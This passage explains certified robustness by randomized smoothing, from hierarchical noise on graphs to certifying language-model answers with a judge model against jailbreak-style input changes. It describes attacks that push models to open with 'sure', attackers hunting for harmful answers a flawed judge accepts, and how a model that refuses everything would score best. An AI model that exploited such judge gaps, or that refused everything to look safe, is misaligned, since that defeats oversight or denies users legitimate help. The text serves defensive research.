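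*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* adds noise to a random selection of nodes or pixels because an attacker may, for example, control a few accounts in a social network completely but have no access to the rest. In the graph experiment, the attacker could delete up to 40 features of one node in Cora-ML, and a good setting selected each node with probability 0.81. If p_A is 0.95, in the worst case 0.19 of it comes from copies where the attacked node has no noise. Dividing the remaining 0.76 by 0.81 gives 0.94, the clean probability for the ordinary certificate on that node's features. The label is safe if that certificate guarantees a probability of at least 0.62, because 0.62 times 0.81 is about one half.

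In this experiment, adding noise to all nodes gave good accuracy but weak certificates, while hiding all the features of selected nodes gave strong certificates but poor accuracy. Hierarchical noise gave a better balance of accuracy and certificate strength. The method certifies each label separately, so it does not account for the attacker having to use the same attack against all the labels.

### Text: a judge for each answer

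A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. If each answer is its own class, a vote has no winner. Seferis and colleagues therefore pass every answer to a judge, usually a second language model, that sorts answers into a few classes. For a robot, the classes can be a fixed list of commands such as "gripper-open". For harmful requests, the classes are harmful and harmless, and the lemma is applied to the event that the judge accepts the answer.

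The third option that Chen and colleagues describe for certifying language models has the same form. A judge returns 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other, and the certificate gives a lower limit on the average score after an attack. They point out that the judge could check code, mathematics or reasoning instead of safety.

Such a certificate guarantees that, for any alteration within the radius, this judge accepts the model's answer to a noisy copy of the altered input with at least the stated probability. The answer may still be false, useless or completely different from the answer to the original input. In the experiments of Seferis and colleagues, the desired response to a harmful request was a refusal, so a model that refuses everything would get the best possible certificate.

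The usual certificate also guarantees only that at least half of the answers remain acceptable. That is enough for a label chosen by majority vote, but a user who receives a single answer wants it to be acceptable nearly every time. Suppose an image gets Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and the judge accepts 99 percent of the answers. The usual radius is 1.16, but an alteration of length 0.5 can already lower the acceptance rate to 91 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent at that length would require an original rate of 99.96 percent. A defender could instead return only answers that the judge has accepted. This ensures the judge's approval without any theorem, and the certificate adds that acceptable answers will remain easy to find.

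This problem is much harder when the attacker changes words. For a single changed word, the masking bound never exceeds the share of words hidden, so a 99 percent guarantee would require hiding 99 percent of the prompt, and the model could give few useful answers from what is left. Chen and colleagues describe a narrower certificate, that the model will not begin its answer with "sure", the opening many attacks are designed to produce. This certificate has the same difficulty, because its threshold is within 0.002 percent of certainty for a vocabulary of that size. They expect certificates for a model's output to remain difficult in practice unless the defender can add facts about the network, so they instead certify a detector with a very low threshold.

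The guarantee is about the judge's verdicts, and judges make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues try to extend it to what the answers are really like. If the judge is wrong with probability e about harmful and harmless answers alike, and it accepts a share q of the answers, then the share that is really harmless is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

When q is above one half and e is below one half, this is at least q. They conclude that a defender can safely use the radius calculated from q without knowing e.

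This conclusion depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally common. Suppose only 40 percent of the answers are harmless, and the judge accepts all of these and 30 percent of the harmful ones. It is wrong about 18 percent of all answers, well below one half, but it accepts 58 percent of them. The procedure would certify that most answers are harmless, although 60 percent are harmful. An attacker could also look for alterations that lead to harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The certificate for the judge's verdicts holds in all these cases, since the judge is part of the base classifier.

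The judge in their experiments was Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. One of the four requests they plot could not be certified because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to noisy copies of the image.

Seferis and colleagues also propose a version for ordinary questions, which have no fixed list of classes. The judge compares each new answer with the earlier ones and counts it as a vote for the first one with the same meaning. The system returns the answer with the most votes. This version doesn't quite fit the lemma, because the class of an answer depends on which answers came before it. The defender can fix this by choosing one answer from a first sample and then counting how many answers in a fresh sample the judge considers equivalent to it.

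If that share is large enough, more than half of the answers after an attack will still be equivalent to the chosen one. The system may pick a different representative for the altered input. If more than half of the answers are equivalent to that one too, the two majorities must overlap, like the two balls in center smoothing, so both representatives are equivalent to some third answer. They need not be equivalent to each other, because small differences in meaning can add up over two paraphrases.
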